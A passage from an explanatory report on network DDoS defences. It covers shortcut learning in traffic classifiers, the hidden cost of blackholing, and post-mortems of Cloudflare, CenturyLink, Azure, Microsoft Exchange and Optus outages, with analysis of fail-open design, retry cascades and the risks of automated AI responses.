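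Another test examined a model trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used set of simulated attacks. The model detected every example of Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into revealing the contents of its memory. In the dataset, the attacker had kept each connection open between messages, so the recorded times were unusually long. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after the server replied, and the model detected none of them.

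The Heartbleed failures were false negatives, but shortcuts can also cause false positives. The researchers found that another model trained on this dataset separated benign from hostile traffic largely by time to live (TTL), a counter in each packet that every router reduces by one. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) traced a similar shortcut to the flat structure of a university campus network, which gave almost all the machines that generated benign traffic the same TTL. A filter with this shortcut could block legitimate visitors because their packets had crossed a different number of routers. The netUnicorn researchers addressed the shortcut by changing how they collected the data, which is more reliable than adjusting the model but requires a network for new experiments.

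Later work has found that these problems persist. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* describes CIC-IDS-2017 as still one of the most used benchmarks, although earlier researchers had found systematic errors in its labels and in how it groups packets into flows. Correcting these errors substantially changes models' measured detection rates. After further cleaning, the corrected set has 1.7 million flows, but only 11 are Heartbleed attacks, far too few to train or test a detector. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) examined a public VPN dataset from the same family that Jacobs and colleagues used, and concluded that much of models' performance on it still comes from shortcuts. Accuracy scores can't reveal this, because shortcuts raise them just as real learning would.

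Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, look for shortcuts before anyone trains a model. Their software extracts every field from the packets in a dataset and measures how much each field *X* reveals about the label *Y*. The measure is adjusted mutual information,

AMI(*X*, *Y*) = (*I* − E[*I*]) / (max{*H*(*X*), *H*(*Y*)} − E[*I*]),

where *I* is the information that the field and the label share, E[*I*] is the amount expected by chance, and *H* is the entropy introduced in the previous section. The score is near zero for an irrelevant field and reaches one for a field that gives the label away. An expert then examines the highest-scoring fields and decides whether each has a genuine connection with the label. The researchers applied the method to 19 public datasets. Because it scores one field at a time, it can miss a shortcut that depends on two fields together.

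The simplest remedy is to remove suspicious fields from the data. *SoK* (2025), a review of classifiers for encrypted traffic, advises researchers not to use hardware addresses, IP addresses or port numbers as features. This is good advice for identifying applications, but it would weaken a DDoS filter, since source port 53 was the clearest sign of the DNS flood against the shop. Wang and colleagues recommend judging each field in the context of the task.

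Most of this research studies academic models that detect intrusions or identify applications. It shows how a learned DDoS filter could block legitimate traffic. How often commercial filters do so is unknown, because vendors rarely publish comparable tests.

### What blackholing discards

Nawrocki and colleagues made one of the few attempts to measure lost legitimate traffic in a working network. They studied conventional blackholing, so their results show the harm of a blunt action, not the errors of a classifier. They worked with a large European internet exchange point, a facility where hundreds of networks connect to exchange traffic. Over 104 days in 2018 and 2019, they matched blackholing announcements with a sample of one packet in 10,000.

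In one study of some 34,000 blackholing events, only about a third coincided with signs of a DDoS attack. Another 13% had almost no visible traffic, and the researchers suspect that operators had started many of these blackholes by hand and forgotten them. Such a blackhole can make an address unreliable for whoever uses it next. Many networks ignored the blackhole announcements, and blackholes for single addresses stopped only half of the traffic on average. Some users could therefore reach an address while others could not, which makes the fault difficult to diagnose.

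To estimate the damage, the researchers needed to know each address's normal traffic, but only 30% of the blackholed addresses had traffic on enough days to show it. For about 1,000 servers with stable traffic patterns, they found 300 events in which packets arrived at the server's usual ports during the blackhole. This is an upper limit on the events that blocked legitimate traffic to those servers, since attackers may have used the same ports. The count leaves out every home user and every address with too little data, so dividing it by the 34,000 blackholes would not give the share that harmed someone.

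Much of the damage was avoidable without machine learning. In 90% of the events with both a traffic anomaly and visible traffic, the network could have stopped the attack by dropping packets from ports that attackers commonly exploit for amplification. But even this narrower rule can block traffic a business needs, as the example of the shop's DNS answers showed.

### Why false positives are under-counted

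When a filter drops a packet, it destroys the best evidence of whether the packet was legitimate. The log records that a rule matched, but not the sender's intent. Unless someone investigates, the block is counted as a successful defence. Users seldom report the mistake. They may assume that the website is down or their phone is faulty, and the same filter may block the support page they need.

The choice of what to count can also hide the harm. If one subscriber behind a CGNAT address joins an attack and the filter blocks the address, the log shows one correct decision, even if 499 other people lose access. Percentages of traffic hide the harm even more. If the provider blackholes the shop during the DNS flood, the shop loses all of its customers, but legitimate packets make up only 5.9% of what the provider discards. If the flood were ten times larger, they would make up 0.6%. Nawrocki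 and colleagues reported packet counts instead of percentages for this reason.

Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as correct detections. Operators could do this by letting through a random 1% of the addresses that their filter flags and watching what those addresses do. In the example at the start of this section, that is about 600 addresses, enough to estimate the precision of 16.5% to within about three percentage points. This would also let through 1% of the detected attackers, which most networks could absorb in quiet periods. During a large attack, when the filter blocks the most traffic, operators might have to suspend the sampling and lose this information about its mistakes.

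Even careful sampling shows only how the filter normally behaves. An attacker can make legitimate traffic look hostile, and a software fault can misclassify nearly everyone's traffic at once, as in a Cloudflare outage in which all traffic received a score of zero.

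## Faults in the mitigation system itself

A defence can take a service offline without misclassifying any requests. A bad data file may crash the software that filters traffic, or a new rule may cut the connections through which routers receive their rules. In the Cloudflare outage that left traffic with a score of zero, an oversized file, rather than an attack, stopped most of the company's core traffic for about three hours.

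### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's proxy servers sit between its customers' websites and their visitors. A component called Bot Management uses a machine-learning model to score each request, and a low score means the request probably came from a program. Customers can write rules that block low-scoring requests. The model needs a file listing its features to run. A database query generated a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each one to all its servers so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

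*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by the company's chief executive (Prince, 2025), traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query listed the names of all the columns in a certain table. Users normally saw that table through a database called "default", while the underlying data sat in another called "r0". Before the change, the query returned only the columns in "default". The new permissions, which Cloudflare introduced to control access more precisely, also made the columns in "r0" visible. Because the query did not specify a database, it now returned both sets, and the duplicates went into the file as extra features.

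To save time, the proxy reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features, well above the roughly 60 the model used. Prince says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, but he also says the bad file had more than 200. The number of entries must have more than tripled to pass the limit, and he does not explain the difference.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one at the time, and the two versions failed differently. The new proxy checked the file against the limit but passed the result to "unwrap", a function that stops the program if it receives an error, so visitors to the affected sites saw an error page. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots therefore blocked many real visitors, while customers whose rules ignored it noticed nothing.

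Engineers were applying the permission change gradually across the database cluster, so each run of the query produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the cluster handled it. If half the cluster had the change and queries were assigned at random, the twelve files generated in an hour would switch between good and bad five or six times. The whole network failed, recovered and failed again until every part of the cluster had the new permissions. The gradual rollout gave no protection, because every proxy loaded whatever file the last query had produced.

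An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customer traffic, and staff began investigating a minute later. But the network kept failing and recovering, which looked like an attack coming in waves, and Cloudflare had recently dealt with very large floods from a botnet called Aisuru. By coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down at the same time, and some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both. Others focused on Workers KV, a storage service that depends on the proxy, and tried to revive it by limiting accounts and shifting traffic.

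At 13:05, staff reduced the damage by switching Workers KV and Cloudflare's login service, Access, to an older version of the proxy. By 13:37, they were confident that the feature file was the cause. They stopped generating new files at 14:24, tested an earlier copy, and had it running worldwide by 14:30, when most traffic recovered. Restarting the stuck services took until 17:06.

The company's own security products slowed the repair. Turnstile, its test for telling people from bots, was part of the login page for the customer dashboard. When Turnstile failed, customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings. Cloudflare's staff had a similar problem. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the plan it published a month later, security systems kept engineers from some of the tools they needed. (The plan gives the length of the outage as about two hours and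 ten minutes, but Prince's timeline implies about three.)

### What the model had to do with it

The machine-learning model did not cause this outage. The new proxy crashed while loading the model's inputs because the list exceeded a limit of 200 entries, a fault that could occur in software without machine learning. The zeros on the old proxy came from a failure to generate scores, and nothing suggests that they reflected anything the model had learned about the requests. Prince's account describes no change to the model beyond the malformed list of features, although Cloudflare has since called the trigger a failed rollout of its machine-learning classifier, which could imply that a new model misbehaved.

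Still, the file existed because of the model. Cloudflare wanted to refresh the model's inputs every few minutes on every server, so it built a channel that could do this without human approval. A routine database change then spread through that channel to the whole network. Customers also relied on the model's score. A rule that blocks every request scoring under 30, for example, also blocks a request that scores zero because the scoring failed. The outage is therefore good evidence about the data pipelines and software around a working model, but it provides almost no evidence about how often models misjudge traffic.

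### Repeat outages and repairs

Cloudflare's network failed again 17 days later, on 5 December. Engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). The company's firewall holds the content of each request in memory while it looks for malicious code, and the engineers were gradually raising the amount it could hold from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool that day, so the engineers turned it off through a different configuration system, which updates every server within seconds.

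They did this with a kill switch intended for misbehaving firewall rules. Staff had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to read the results the rule would have produced. This bug had been in the old proxy's code for many years. It made the proxy return errors for about 25 minutes to customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The new proxy, which had crashed in November, was unaffected. The fault was a failure of conventional automation, and Cloudflare mentions no machine learning in its account of it.

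Another conventional failure came from the repair programme itself. Some customers bring their own IP address prefixes to Cloudflare, which announces them in BGP. Staff used to remove these prefixes by hand when a customer left, and Cloudflare wanted to automate this risky work. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how the new task queried a database for prefixes marked "pending delete" but left the value of that field empty. The server ignored the empty field and returned all the prefixes, which the task then began to delete.

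An engineer stopped the task 50 minutes later, after it had withdrawn about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of all those that customers had brought. The services behind them became unreachable. Many customers could restore their own prefixes from the dashboard, but for about 300 prefixes the task had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to rebuild these. The last prefixes returned at 23:03 UTC, just over five hours after the first withdrawals, although Cloudflare's post gives the total as six hours and seven minutes. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take to remove a prefix, but not what would happen when a program made changes that no customer had requested. Cloudflare also reported that an automated routing policy had leaked some routes from its Miami data centre a month earlier.

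In spring 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the repair programme. Most internal configuration changes now go out in stages. A server that receives a file it cannot read should keep using the previous version, or let traffic through if there is none. Staff have backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April. AI tools check all new code against a set of engineering rules, one of which bans "unwrap" outside tests and build scripts. Cloudflare does not say how many violations the tools miss.

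Cloudflare claims that this work would have prevented the November and December outages. This is plausible, since the changes address the specific errors behind both. But it is the company's own assessment, and the next fault will probably involve another assumption that no one has thought to check.

### CenturyLink, August 2020

The channel that distributes a defence can fail. At 10:03 UTC on Sunday 30 August 2020, the network of CenturyLink, one of the largest internet providers in the United States, stopped working. In a status update, the company blamed a Flowspec rule that it said had prevented BGP from working.

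In *August 30th 2020*, Prince (2020) reconstructed the outage from outside CenturyLink on the day it happened. Routers exchange BGP messages over TCP, usually on port 179, so a rule that discards all TCP packets to that port would cut every router off from its neighbours. Prince offered such a rule as an illustration because he did not know what the real one contained. He thought CenturyLink might have issued the real rule to block an attack.

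He attributes the length of the outage to a loop. If the rule blocks BGP, it breaks the session that delivered it, so the router drops the rule and can reconnect. The router then works through a long queue of updates until it reaches the rule again, which breaks the new session. Each cycle adds to the queue and uses more of the router's memory and processing power.

Measurements of the wider internet fit this account. Networks normally exchange up to 2 megabytes of BGP updates every 15 minutes. During the outage, this rose to more than 26 megabytes and stayed high. A rule that simply shut BGP down should have caused one burst of updates followed by quiet. The measurements don't show what the rule contained or who wrote it. Another account, based on a copied customer notice rather than a published post-mortem, attributes the outage to a wildcard (an entry that matches any value) in the Flowspec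 rule. That explanation remains unconfirmed.

CenturyLink took more than four hours to restore service. Prince suggested that the overloaded routers may have been hard to log in to. Several other large providers disconnected from CenturyLink, apparently at its request, to reduce the flow of updates. Prince also said the rule may have come from a customer, which would have made it harder to trace, because some providers accept Flowspec rules from the networks they serve. Cloudflare had caused an outage of its own with Flowspec more than seven years earlier and had since stopped using it.

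Other automated systems reduced the damage. Within eight minutes, Cloudflare's software had stopped using CenturyLink in all 48 cities where the two networks connected and moved the traffic to other providers. Connection errors fell to about a quarter of their peak. But many hosting companies had no other provider, and CenturyLink's routers kept announcing some routes after their owners withdrew them, which drew traffic into a network that could not deliver it. Global traffic fell by 3.5%.

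The case shows how a fast distribution system can disable itself. Neither CenturyLink's explanation, as Prince reports it, nor Prince's own reconstruction involves machine learning, but a rule written by an AI system would have spread in the same way.

### Azure, July 2024

On 30 July 2024, users around the world had trouble reaching Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, and some Microsoft 365 services. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft* (2024), Microsoft first said that a DDoS attack had triggered the outage and that an error in its defences had amplified the attack. SecurityWeek, citing the BBC, listed water utilities, courts and banks among the organisations affected. Microsoft later gave a different explanation, but the first one is still easy to find in summaries of the incident.

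Workspot's *Azure Network Infrastructure* (2024), a notice from one of Azure's customers, reproduces Microsoft's preliminary review. The attack flooded several sites of Azure Front Door with connection requests from 10:15 to 10:45 UTC. Azure Front Door is a service that distributes web traffic across nearly 200 locations. The automated defence stopped the flood with little effect on customers.

The outage began an hour later, at 11:45, when the defence was switching itself off. During an attack, Azure sends traffic through protection equipment, and afterwards it restores the direct routes. At one European site, a local power cut had stopped the control system from updating the routes, so traffic within Europe kept passing through the protection equipment. Microsoft says this alone would have done no harm. But an unrelated, unnoticed configuration error also sent traffic from outside Europe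 to the same equipment. The combined load caused congestion, and customers in several regions had slow or failed connections.

Microsoft's monitoring detected the problem within two minutes. The diagnosis took much longer, according to *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a copied timeline that appears to come from Microsoft's later review. Engineers linked the customers' trouble to one European site at 12:10 and confirmed the congestion at 12:55. By 13:58 they had rerouted enough traffic to end most of the disruption. At 16:15, while investigating the remaining failures, they found a network device that was still attracting traffic after the control system had told it to stop. They sent the instruction again, but could not reach the device and had to remove it from the network. Service returned to normal at 19:43.

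Neither version of the review mentions machine learning. Microsoft has said elsewhere that Azure's defences respond to deviations from baselines, which software may have learned from past traffic. But the defence detected the attack correctly, and the fault was in the routing that followed. This was another failure of conventional automation, and it shows that ending a mitigation can be as risky as starting one.

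### Speed, errors and diagnosis

| Outage | How the fault spread | Missing check | Behaviour on error | Time to correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | To all servers with each bad file | Size and duplicates, before release | Errors on new proxy, zero scores on old | About 2 h 10 min |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | To all servers within seconds | Trial of the switch on this type of rule | Errors on old proxy | Under 25 min |
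| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Prefix by prefix for 50 min | Limit on the number of deletions | Routes withdrawn | 50 min |
| CenturyLink, August 2020 | Across the network, probably within seconds | Whether the rule matched BGP | BGP sessions broke, probably repeatedly | Not published; repair took over 4 h |
| Azure, July 2024 | From one site to several regions through congestion | Traffic crossing between regions | Old routes stayed in place | 70 min for the congestion, 4.5 h for the faulty device |

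Slower propagation helped most in February 2026, when three-quarters of the customers' prefixes were still in place after 50 minutes. A change that reaches every server in seconds leaves no healthy part of the network for comparison, and staff can't stop it halfway. But a fast change is sometimes easier to diagnose. In December 2025, the errors began as soon as engineers made a change, so the engineers quickly knew what to reverse. In November, engineers changed a database that seemed to have little to do with web traffic, and the first errors came about 20 minutes later.

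Faults in a defence are also easy to mistake for attacks. Both cause errors, congestion and sudden changes in traffic, and the people investigating often deal with real attacks. Cloudflare suspected a botnet, and Microsoft at first described its outage as an attack that its defences had made worse. If staff mistake a fault for an attack, they may tighten the filters causing the problem.

### Checking data that the system generates

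Engineers routinely check data from customers, because customers make mistakes and some are malicious. They are more likely to trust files their own software produces. After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as user input.

The proxy compared the number of features with a limit and detected that the file was too large, but it had no safe response. A check is also more useful before distribution, because rejecting a file once at the source does less harm than having every server in the world reject it. Before releasing a new feature file, a program could look for repeated names and compare the number of features with the previous version. A jump from 60 to more than 200 within five minutes should stop the release. Such a check would sometimes reject a valid update, but this would do little harm because the model would run on slightly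 older inputs until someone reviewed the update.

Checks on size and format cannot detect every bad file. If the proxy's limit had been 500, the duplicated file would probably have loaded, and the model might have scored requests from malformed inputs. Without a crash, the error might have been harder to find. To catch such faults, an operator has to run the model with the new file on a sample of recent traffic and compare the scores with those from the old file. If every request in the sample scored zero, that would be an obvious warning.

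Other systems need checks suited to what they distribute. CenturyLink's routers could have refused any rule that would discard BGP traffic between them. The checking program has to work out whether a rule would match a BGP packet between the operator's own routers, not just search for port 179, because a rule that discards all TCP traffic also blocks BGP without naming the port. Flowspec's standard safeguard checks only who may send a rule, not what the rule will do. A simple upper limit would have helped with Cloudflare's deletion task. The company now plans to automatically halt any process that withdraws prefixes too quickly or too broadly.

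The checking software can fail as well. In October 2025, Azure Front Door went down when a faulty configuration stopped many of its servers from loading properly. InfoQ (2025) reports that a software defect let the deployment bypass Microsoft's system for blocking such changes. Microsoft now aims to be able to restore any or all of the service's more than 210 sites within about ten minutes, even in the worst case. Fast recovery complements checking because it makes an operator less dependent on catching every error in advance.

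### Failing open or closed

When a filter breaks, it can fail open and let all traffic through, or fail closed and let none through. In November 2025, Cloudflare's new proxy failed closed. There is no indication that anyone had chosen this behavior, and the programmers had assumed that the error could not occur.

The argument for failing open is that most traffic is legitimate. A broken filter can't distinguish hostile senders from legitimate ones, so the operator has to decide based on the hostile share of all senders. Failing open does less harm when that share is below the threshold from the previous section, which was 9.1% when admitting a hostile address did ten times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. On an ordinary day, with 0.1% of addresses hostile, failing closed does about 100 times as much harm as failing open. Cloudflare drew the same conclusion about bot scores. It believed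 that if its proxy had fallen back on safe default settings in November, it would at worst have lost some recent fine-tuning of its bot detection, and customers would probably not have noticed.

During a large attack, failing open can become more harmful than failing closed. If four million hostile addresses join the 10 million in the earlier example, 28.6% of the total are hostile, and failing open does about four times as much harm as failing closed. Even then, failing closed takes the protected service offline, as blackholing does, so it makes most sense where the flood would also overwhelm other customers on the same links. An attacker who can crash a filter that always fails open also doesn't need to evade it.

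Failing closed makes the most sense when one hostile request can do lasting damage. If letting in one intruder is 100,000 times as harmful as turning away one user, the threshold falls to 0.001%, and the system should fail closed even on an ordinary day. Cloudflare's login service, Access, failed closed in November. Most people who tried to log in saw an error page, but none of them reached the protected application without authentication, and sessions that were already open continued. This seriously inconvenienced the companies that used Access, but it was probably better than opening their internal systems to anyone. The firewall in the December outage is a harder case. If it had failed open, websites with the React flaw would have lost a layer of protection just as attackers were learning of the flaw, but every other site would have kept working normally.

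Cloudflare prefers to "fail stale", which means continuing with the last configuration that worked. For the feature file this is better than either extreme, because a list of features that is a few hours old is still nearly right. Failing stale is less safe for routes. The Azure site that lost contact with its control system also kept its last working configuration, and those routes had been correct during the attack an hour earlier. They became harmful because the rest of the network had since changed. An operator can limit this risk by giving stored settings an expiry time, but it must still decide what the system should do when they expire.

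The best choice can also differ between customers of the same service. A news site might accept more bots to stay online, while a bank might prefer to close its payment pages. Cloudflare has said that some of its services will probably let customers choose. Either fallback is software that rarely runs, so it needs regular testing under realistic conditions. Cloudflare's kill switch had an established procedure, which staff followed correctly in December, but the switch failed the first time they used it on a particular type of rule.

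## How automated responses spread an outage

Most of the outages described so far began with a faulty file, rule or command that reached too many machines. An outage can also spread through automated responses that work as designed. A traffic manager should move users off a dead server, and a router should disconnect before it runs out of memory. These responses cause problems when many devices respond at once, because each response changes the conditions for the others.

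### Rerouting onto the surviving servers

Suppose 100 identical servers share traffic evenly, each running at 80% of capacity. Fourteen fail, and a traffic manager sends their users to the other 86, which then run at 93% of capacity. Users notice nothing. If traffic then grows by 10%, the 86 servers have enough work to fill 88, or 102% of their capacity, and requests begin to queue.

If the overload makes one more server stop responding, the load on each remaining server rises to 103.5%. It reaches 116% after ten such failures and 176% when 50 servers are left. Each failure adds more load per remaining server than the last, so the collapse speeds up.

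In general, if servers start at a load ρ, a share *f* of them fails and traffic grows by a share *g*, the survivors run at

ρ(1 + *g*) / (1 − *f*).

They stay within capacity only if ρ is at most (1 − *f*)/(1 + *g*), which is 78% here. An engineer who considered the failures and the extra traffic separately would have thought 80% safe, because the failures alone bring the load to 93% and the extra traffic alone brings it to 88%.

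The traffic manager makes the outage worse because it moves the load without reducing it, so the system may end up serving almost no one. Turning away 2.3% of requests would have kept the 86 servers within capacity (a later section covers such load caps).

### Why retries keep a system down

Repairing the servers may not end the outage. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) calls an outage that outlasts its original cause a metastable failure. A trigger pushes the system into a state where it completes very little useful work, and a sustaining effect, often retried requests, keeps it there. This happens only in systems that receive load they cannot control, such as requests from the public.

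Suppose engineers repair all 100 servers and demand returns to 80 servers' worth of work. Each client makes up to three attempts before giving up, so while every attempt fails, this demand produces 240 servers' worth of attempts. The servers could in principle complete 100 servers' worth, but they are working through long queues. By the time they reach a request, its sender has often stopped waiting and sent another, so the servers use up their capacity on answers that nobody will receive.

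In this simplified case, the system recovers by itself only when demand falls below 100/3, about 33 servers' worth. Between 33 and 100, the same servers under the same demand can be healthy or down, depending on what happened earlier. Bronson and colleagues call a healthy system in this range vulnerable, and point out that operators often choose to run systems this way because it uses equipment more efficiently.

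### Microsoft Exchange, November 2026

Rerouting and retries together disabled Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service, on 12 and 13 November 2026. Connections to Microsoft 365 pass through gateway servers, which forward them to email, Teams and other services. Microsoft runs two separate gateway systems so that a service can switch between them. Exchange Online cannot switch "for scale reasons", according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

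A fix that Microsoft began to deploy in July introduced a hidden defect into the gateway that Exchange used. Exame's *Por que o Outlook caiu?* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for the platform, attributes the defect to lock contention. A lock allows only one task at a time to use a shared resource. Under heavy load, tasks queued for the lock until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines. Microsoft deployed the fix in stages over several weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

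IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* reports that a routing problem in the eastern United States made Teams connections time out, so software moved Teams traffic to the gateway that Teams shared with Exchange. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was also out of service. Lamanna blamed this on an unrelated issue from the previous day, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published four days later, attributes it to planned maintenance. American traffic then reached its daily peak.

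Microsoft maintains the gateway would have coped without the defect. In the formula above, the margin looked adequate because engineers assumed servers could run close to their rated capacity, but the defect made the servers fail at a lower load.

The timeline combines outside measurements from Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) with Microsoft's account, as reported by Office Watch, IBTimes UK, Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* and 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

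| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 Nov, 01:07 | Software moves Teams to the shared gateway |
| 16:20 | Engineers receive an urgent alert; official start of the outage |
| 17:33 | Exchange traffic begins to collapse in Santiago and Chicago, then across most of the US and Canada |
| 17:52 | London, Brazil and India are down |
| 19:20 | Engineers establish that missing servers, not extra users, are causing the overload |
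| 22:00 | Restarts and attempts to bypass faulty components have not worked |
| 13 Nov, 00:30 | Engineers trace the failures to competing processes |
| 07:20 | Engineers begin to deploy a fix |
| 11:20 | Exchange traffic starts to recover |
| 16:10 | Official end of the impact on users |

When a server stopped responding, traffic software sent that server's users to healthy servers, which then hit the same defect. Once North American capacity ran out, the software sent traffic to other regions. Microsoft divides the gateway into partitions meant to contain a failure, but Lamanna said a separate issue stopped them from working. He said more than 80% of servers were unresponsive. According to IBTimes UK's account of the final report, this figure applies to North America.

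Infoblox, a network security company, analyzed traffic data that its Kentik business collects from broadband providers. It dates the start of the outage to 17:35, over an hour later than Microsoft does. By 17:49, half of the 32 locations that went offline had lost more than half their normal Exchange traffic. After an hour, total Exchange traffic was down 84%. Both start times could be right, because a cascade begins slowly, while few servers have failed, and then accelerates. Engineers may therefore have had about an hour between the alert and the worldwide collapse, but they needed three hours to work out why the servers were overloaded.

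In the same data, connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above normal for the time of day as phones and copies of Outlook kept retrying, while responses fell to about 73% below normal. If only a fifth of the servers were working, each would have received about eight times its usual number of attempts. This is a rough estimate because Kentik counts network flows, which do not correspond exactly to requests. Infoblox classes the outage as a metastable failure, but the defect was still present for most of it, so the outage's length does not show how long retries alone would have kept Exchange down.

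Microsoft's recovery software could not restore service. It normally returns individual servers to a gateway that is otherwise working, and Lamanna said it was not designed for a gateway that was mostly unresponsive. Restarted servers received the waiting traffic at once and stopped responding again. In the worked example, ten restored servers would face up to 240 servers' worth of attempts, 24 times what they could handle. Microsoft's tools for undoing recent changes did not help because the faulty change was months old.

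Engineers eventually switched off some of the automatic redirection. They took servers out of service in large groups, often more than half of a region, so that enough capacity would come back at the same time. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) lists five steps for each server: remove it, restart it, apply the fix, restart it again and return it to service. When traffic began to recover, connection attempts jumped again as waiting devices reconnected.

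Microsoft kept most delayed email safe by extending Exchange's retry period from 24 to 48 hours. These slower retries helped, but millions of devices did harm by retrying every few seconds. The wider internet kept working. Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, counts 7.7 million user reports in 60 hours but finds no change in general internet delays. Reports of trouble with Gmail rose to more than 40 times their normal level, probably because people blamed Gmail when their messages to Outlook users bounced. Such reports can mislead an operator that uses them as telemetry.

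Microsoft attributed the outage to "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). This was a failure of conventional automation. The planned repairs include smaller failure zones, a partitioned gateway and a different response when Teams connections fail, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

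### Protective disconnection

Many systems remove a machine from service when it seems unhealthy. This works well if the machine itself is at fault, but a system can remove every machine at once if they all depend on something that has failed.

Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an outage in Sweden on 29 September 2026 that automated restarts made worse. A software deployment at a busy hour cleared cached account information, and two defects sent most lookups directly to a backend service, whose traffic rose to about 20 times normal. Its servers ran out of network connections. An automated health check restarted servers that could not connect to a database, including those with no connections left. The remaining servers had to handle the same requests as well as clients' retries, and more of them failed the check.

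The database was healthy throughout. Engineers added servers, memory and computing power, but this did not restore service. After more than five hours, they changed the health check so it no longer depended on a remote connection, and service recovered within 18 minutes. The backend supported Azure's AI services, including its hosted OpenAI models, but in Microsoft's account, no AI model made any of the decisions.

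Optus, Australia's second-largest telecom company, described its outage of 8 November 2023 in a submission to a Senate inquiry. While its parent company, Singtel, was upgrading software at an internet exchange in North America, Optus began to receive different routing information through another Singtel router. The changes spread through several layers of the Optus network. At about 4:05 a.m., they exceeded preset safety limits on about 90 routers, which disconnected themselves from the core network. Optus said the limits were default settings from the manufacturer, Cisco.

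Disconnecting can protect a router, which may crash if it accepts more routes than its memory can hold. Canada's Rogers network, covered in a later section, failed in 2022 when its core routers had no such protection. But Optus's routers had similar limits and received the same information, so they disconnected almost simultaneously. Around 10 million customers lost service for much of the day, and Optus had to send staff to some sites to reconnect or restart routers by hand.

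Richard Bean's 2024 review for the Australian government examined another automatic response, in which base stations stop transmitting when they lose contact with the core network. Some Optus base stations failed to do this. A phone that cannot find its own network can make emergency calls through a competitor's, but these base stations allowed phones to stay attached to a network that could not carry their calls. Australia's communications regulator later found that 2,145 people had been unable to reach emergency services. Whether equipment should have disconnected automatically depended on whether users had an alternative. The routers' disconnection did great harm, but switching off these base stations would have helped phones connect to another network for emergency calls.

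Optus attributed its outage to routing changes and fixed limits, so this was another failure of conventional automation. A lower limit would have cut routers off sooner, and a much higher one might have let them crash. An operator could instead make a router discard the excess routes and keep its existing ones, or allow only a few routers to disconnect until someone has checked the cause.

### Giving AI the same powers

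The Exchange and Optus outages both show that an action can be right for one server or router but cause an outage when hundreds of machines take it together. The same would be true if a learned model made the decisions. If the model moved all the traffic from 14 failed servers to the other 86, the load on those 86 would still rise to 93%. Neither outage shows how often an AI system would choose the wrong action.

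A learned model might rate rerouting as more likely to be safe than engineers would. According to IBTimes UK, Lamanna told colleagues that the failed gateway component had gone through "roughly ten years" of acceptable failures. Training data from those ten years would have included many cases in which rerouting worked. Engineers could add simulated cascades to the data, but to reproduce this one, they would have had to simulate a defect that Microsoft's load tests had missed.

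AI could also help engineers diagnose an outage. Engineers took three hours to establish that Exchange had lost servers rather than gained users. Software that compared total incoming traffic with the number of working servers might have found this much sooner, although a simple rule could have done the same. Microsoft now plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyse system health data. This is a smaller step than letting the agents redirect traffic, because an engineer can still reject a mistaken diagnosis.

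*6G Resilience* (Alves, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on future mobile networks, proposes using AI to recover from faults and reconfigure networks without human help. It also says that the field lacks a compact, comparable set of measures for how quickly networks detect and repair faults and how well they maintain service. Without such measures, an operator would struggle to tell whether a learned recovery system was safer than the rules it replaced.

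Copies of one model could fail together, as the Optus routers did. If an operator installs the same model at every site and all the sites receive the same misleading telemetry, the copies will probably make the same mistake. Using different models reduces this risk, but the models may then work against each other, especially when they respond to old measurements.

### Delay that makes traffic swing

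Suppose two 100 Gbps links carry a combined 120 Gbps. An even split would put 60 Gbps on each, but link A carries 80 and link B carries 40. A controller measures the imbalance and moves traffic once a minute. Because telemetry takes time to arrive, each decision uses the measurement from a minute earlier.

Let *x*ₜ be the amount by which link A exceeds 60 Gbps at minute *t*, and let *a* be the share of the measured excess that the controller moves. Then

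*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ − *a* *x*ₜ₋₁.

The table starts with an excess of 20 Gbps that has already lasted a minute. A negative number means that link B has the excess.

| Share moved, *a* | Start | 1 min | 2 min | 3 min | 4 min | 5 min | 6 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | −20 | −20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 120% | 20 | −4 | −28 | −23.2 | 10.4 | 38.2 | 25.8 |

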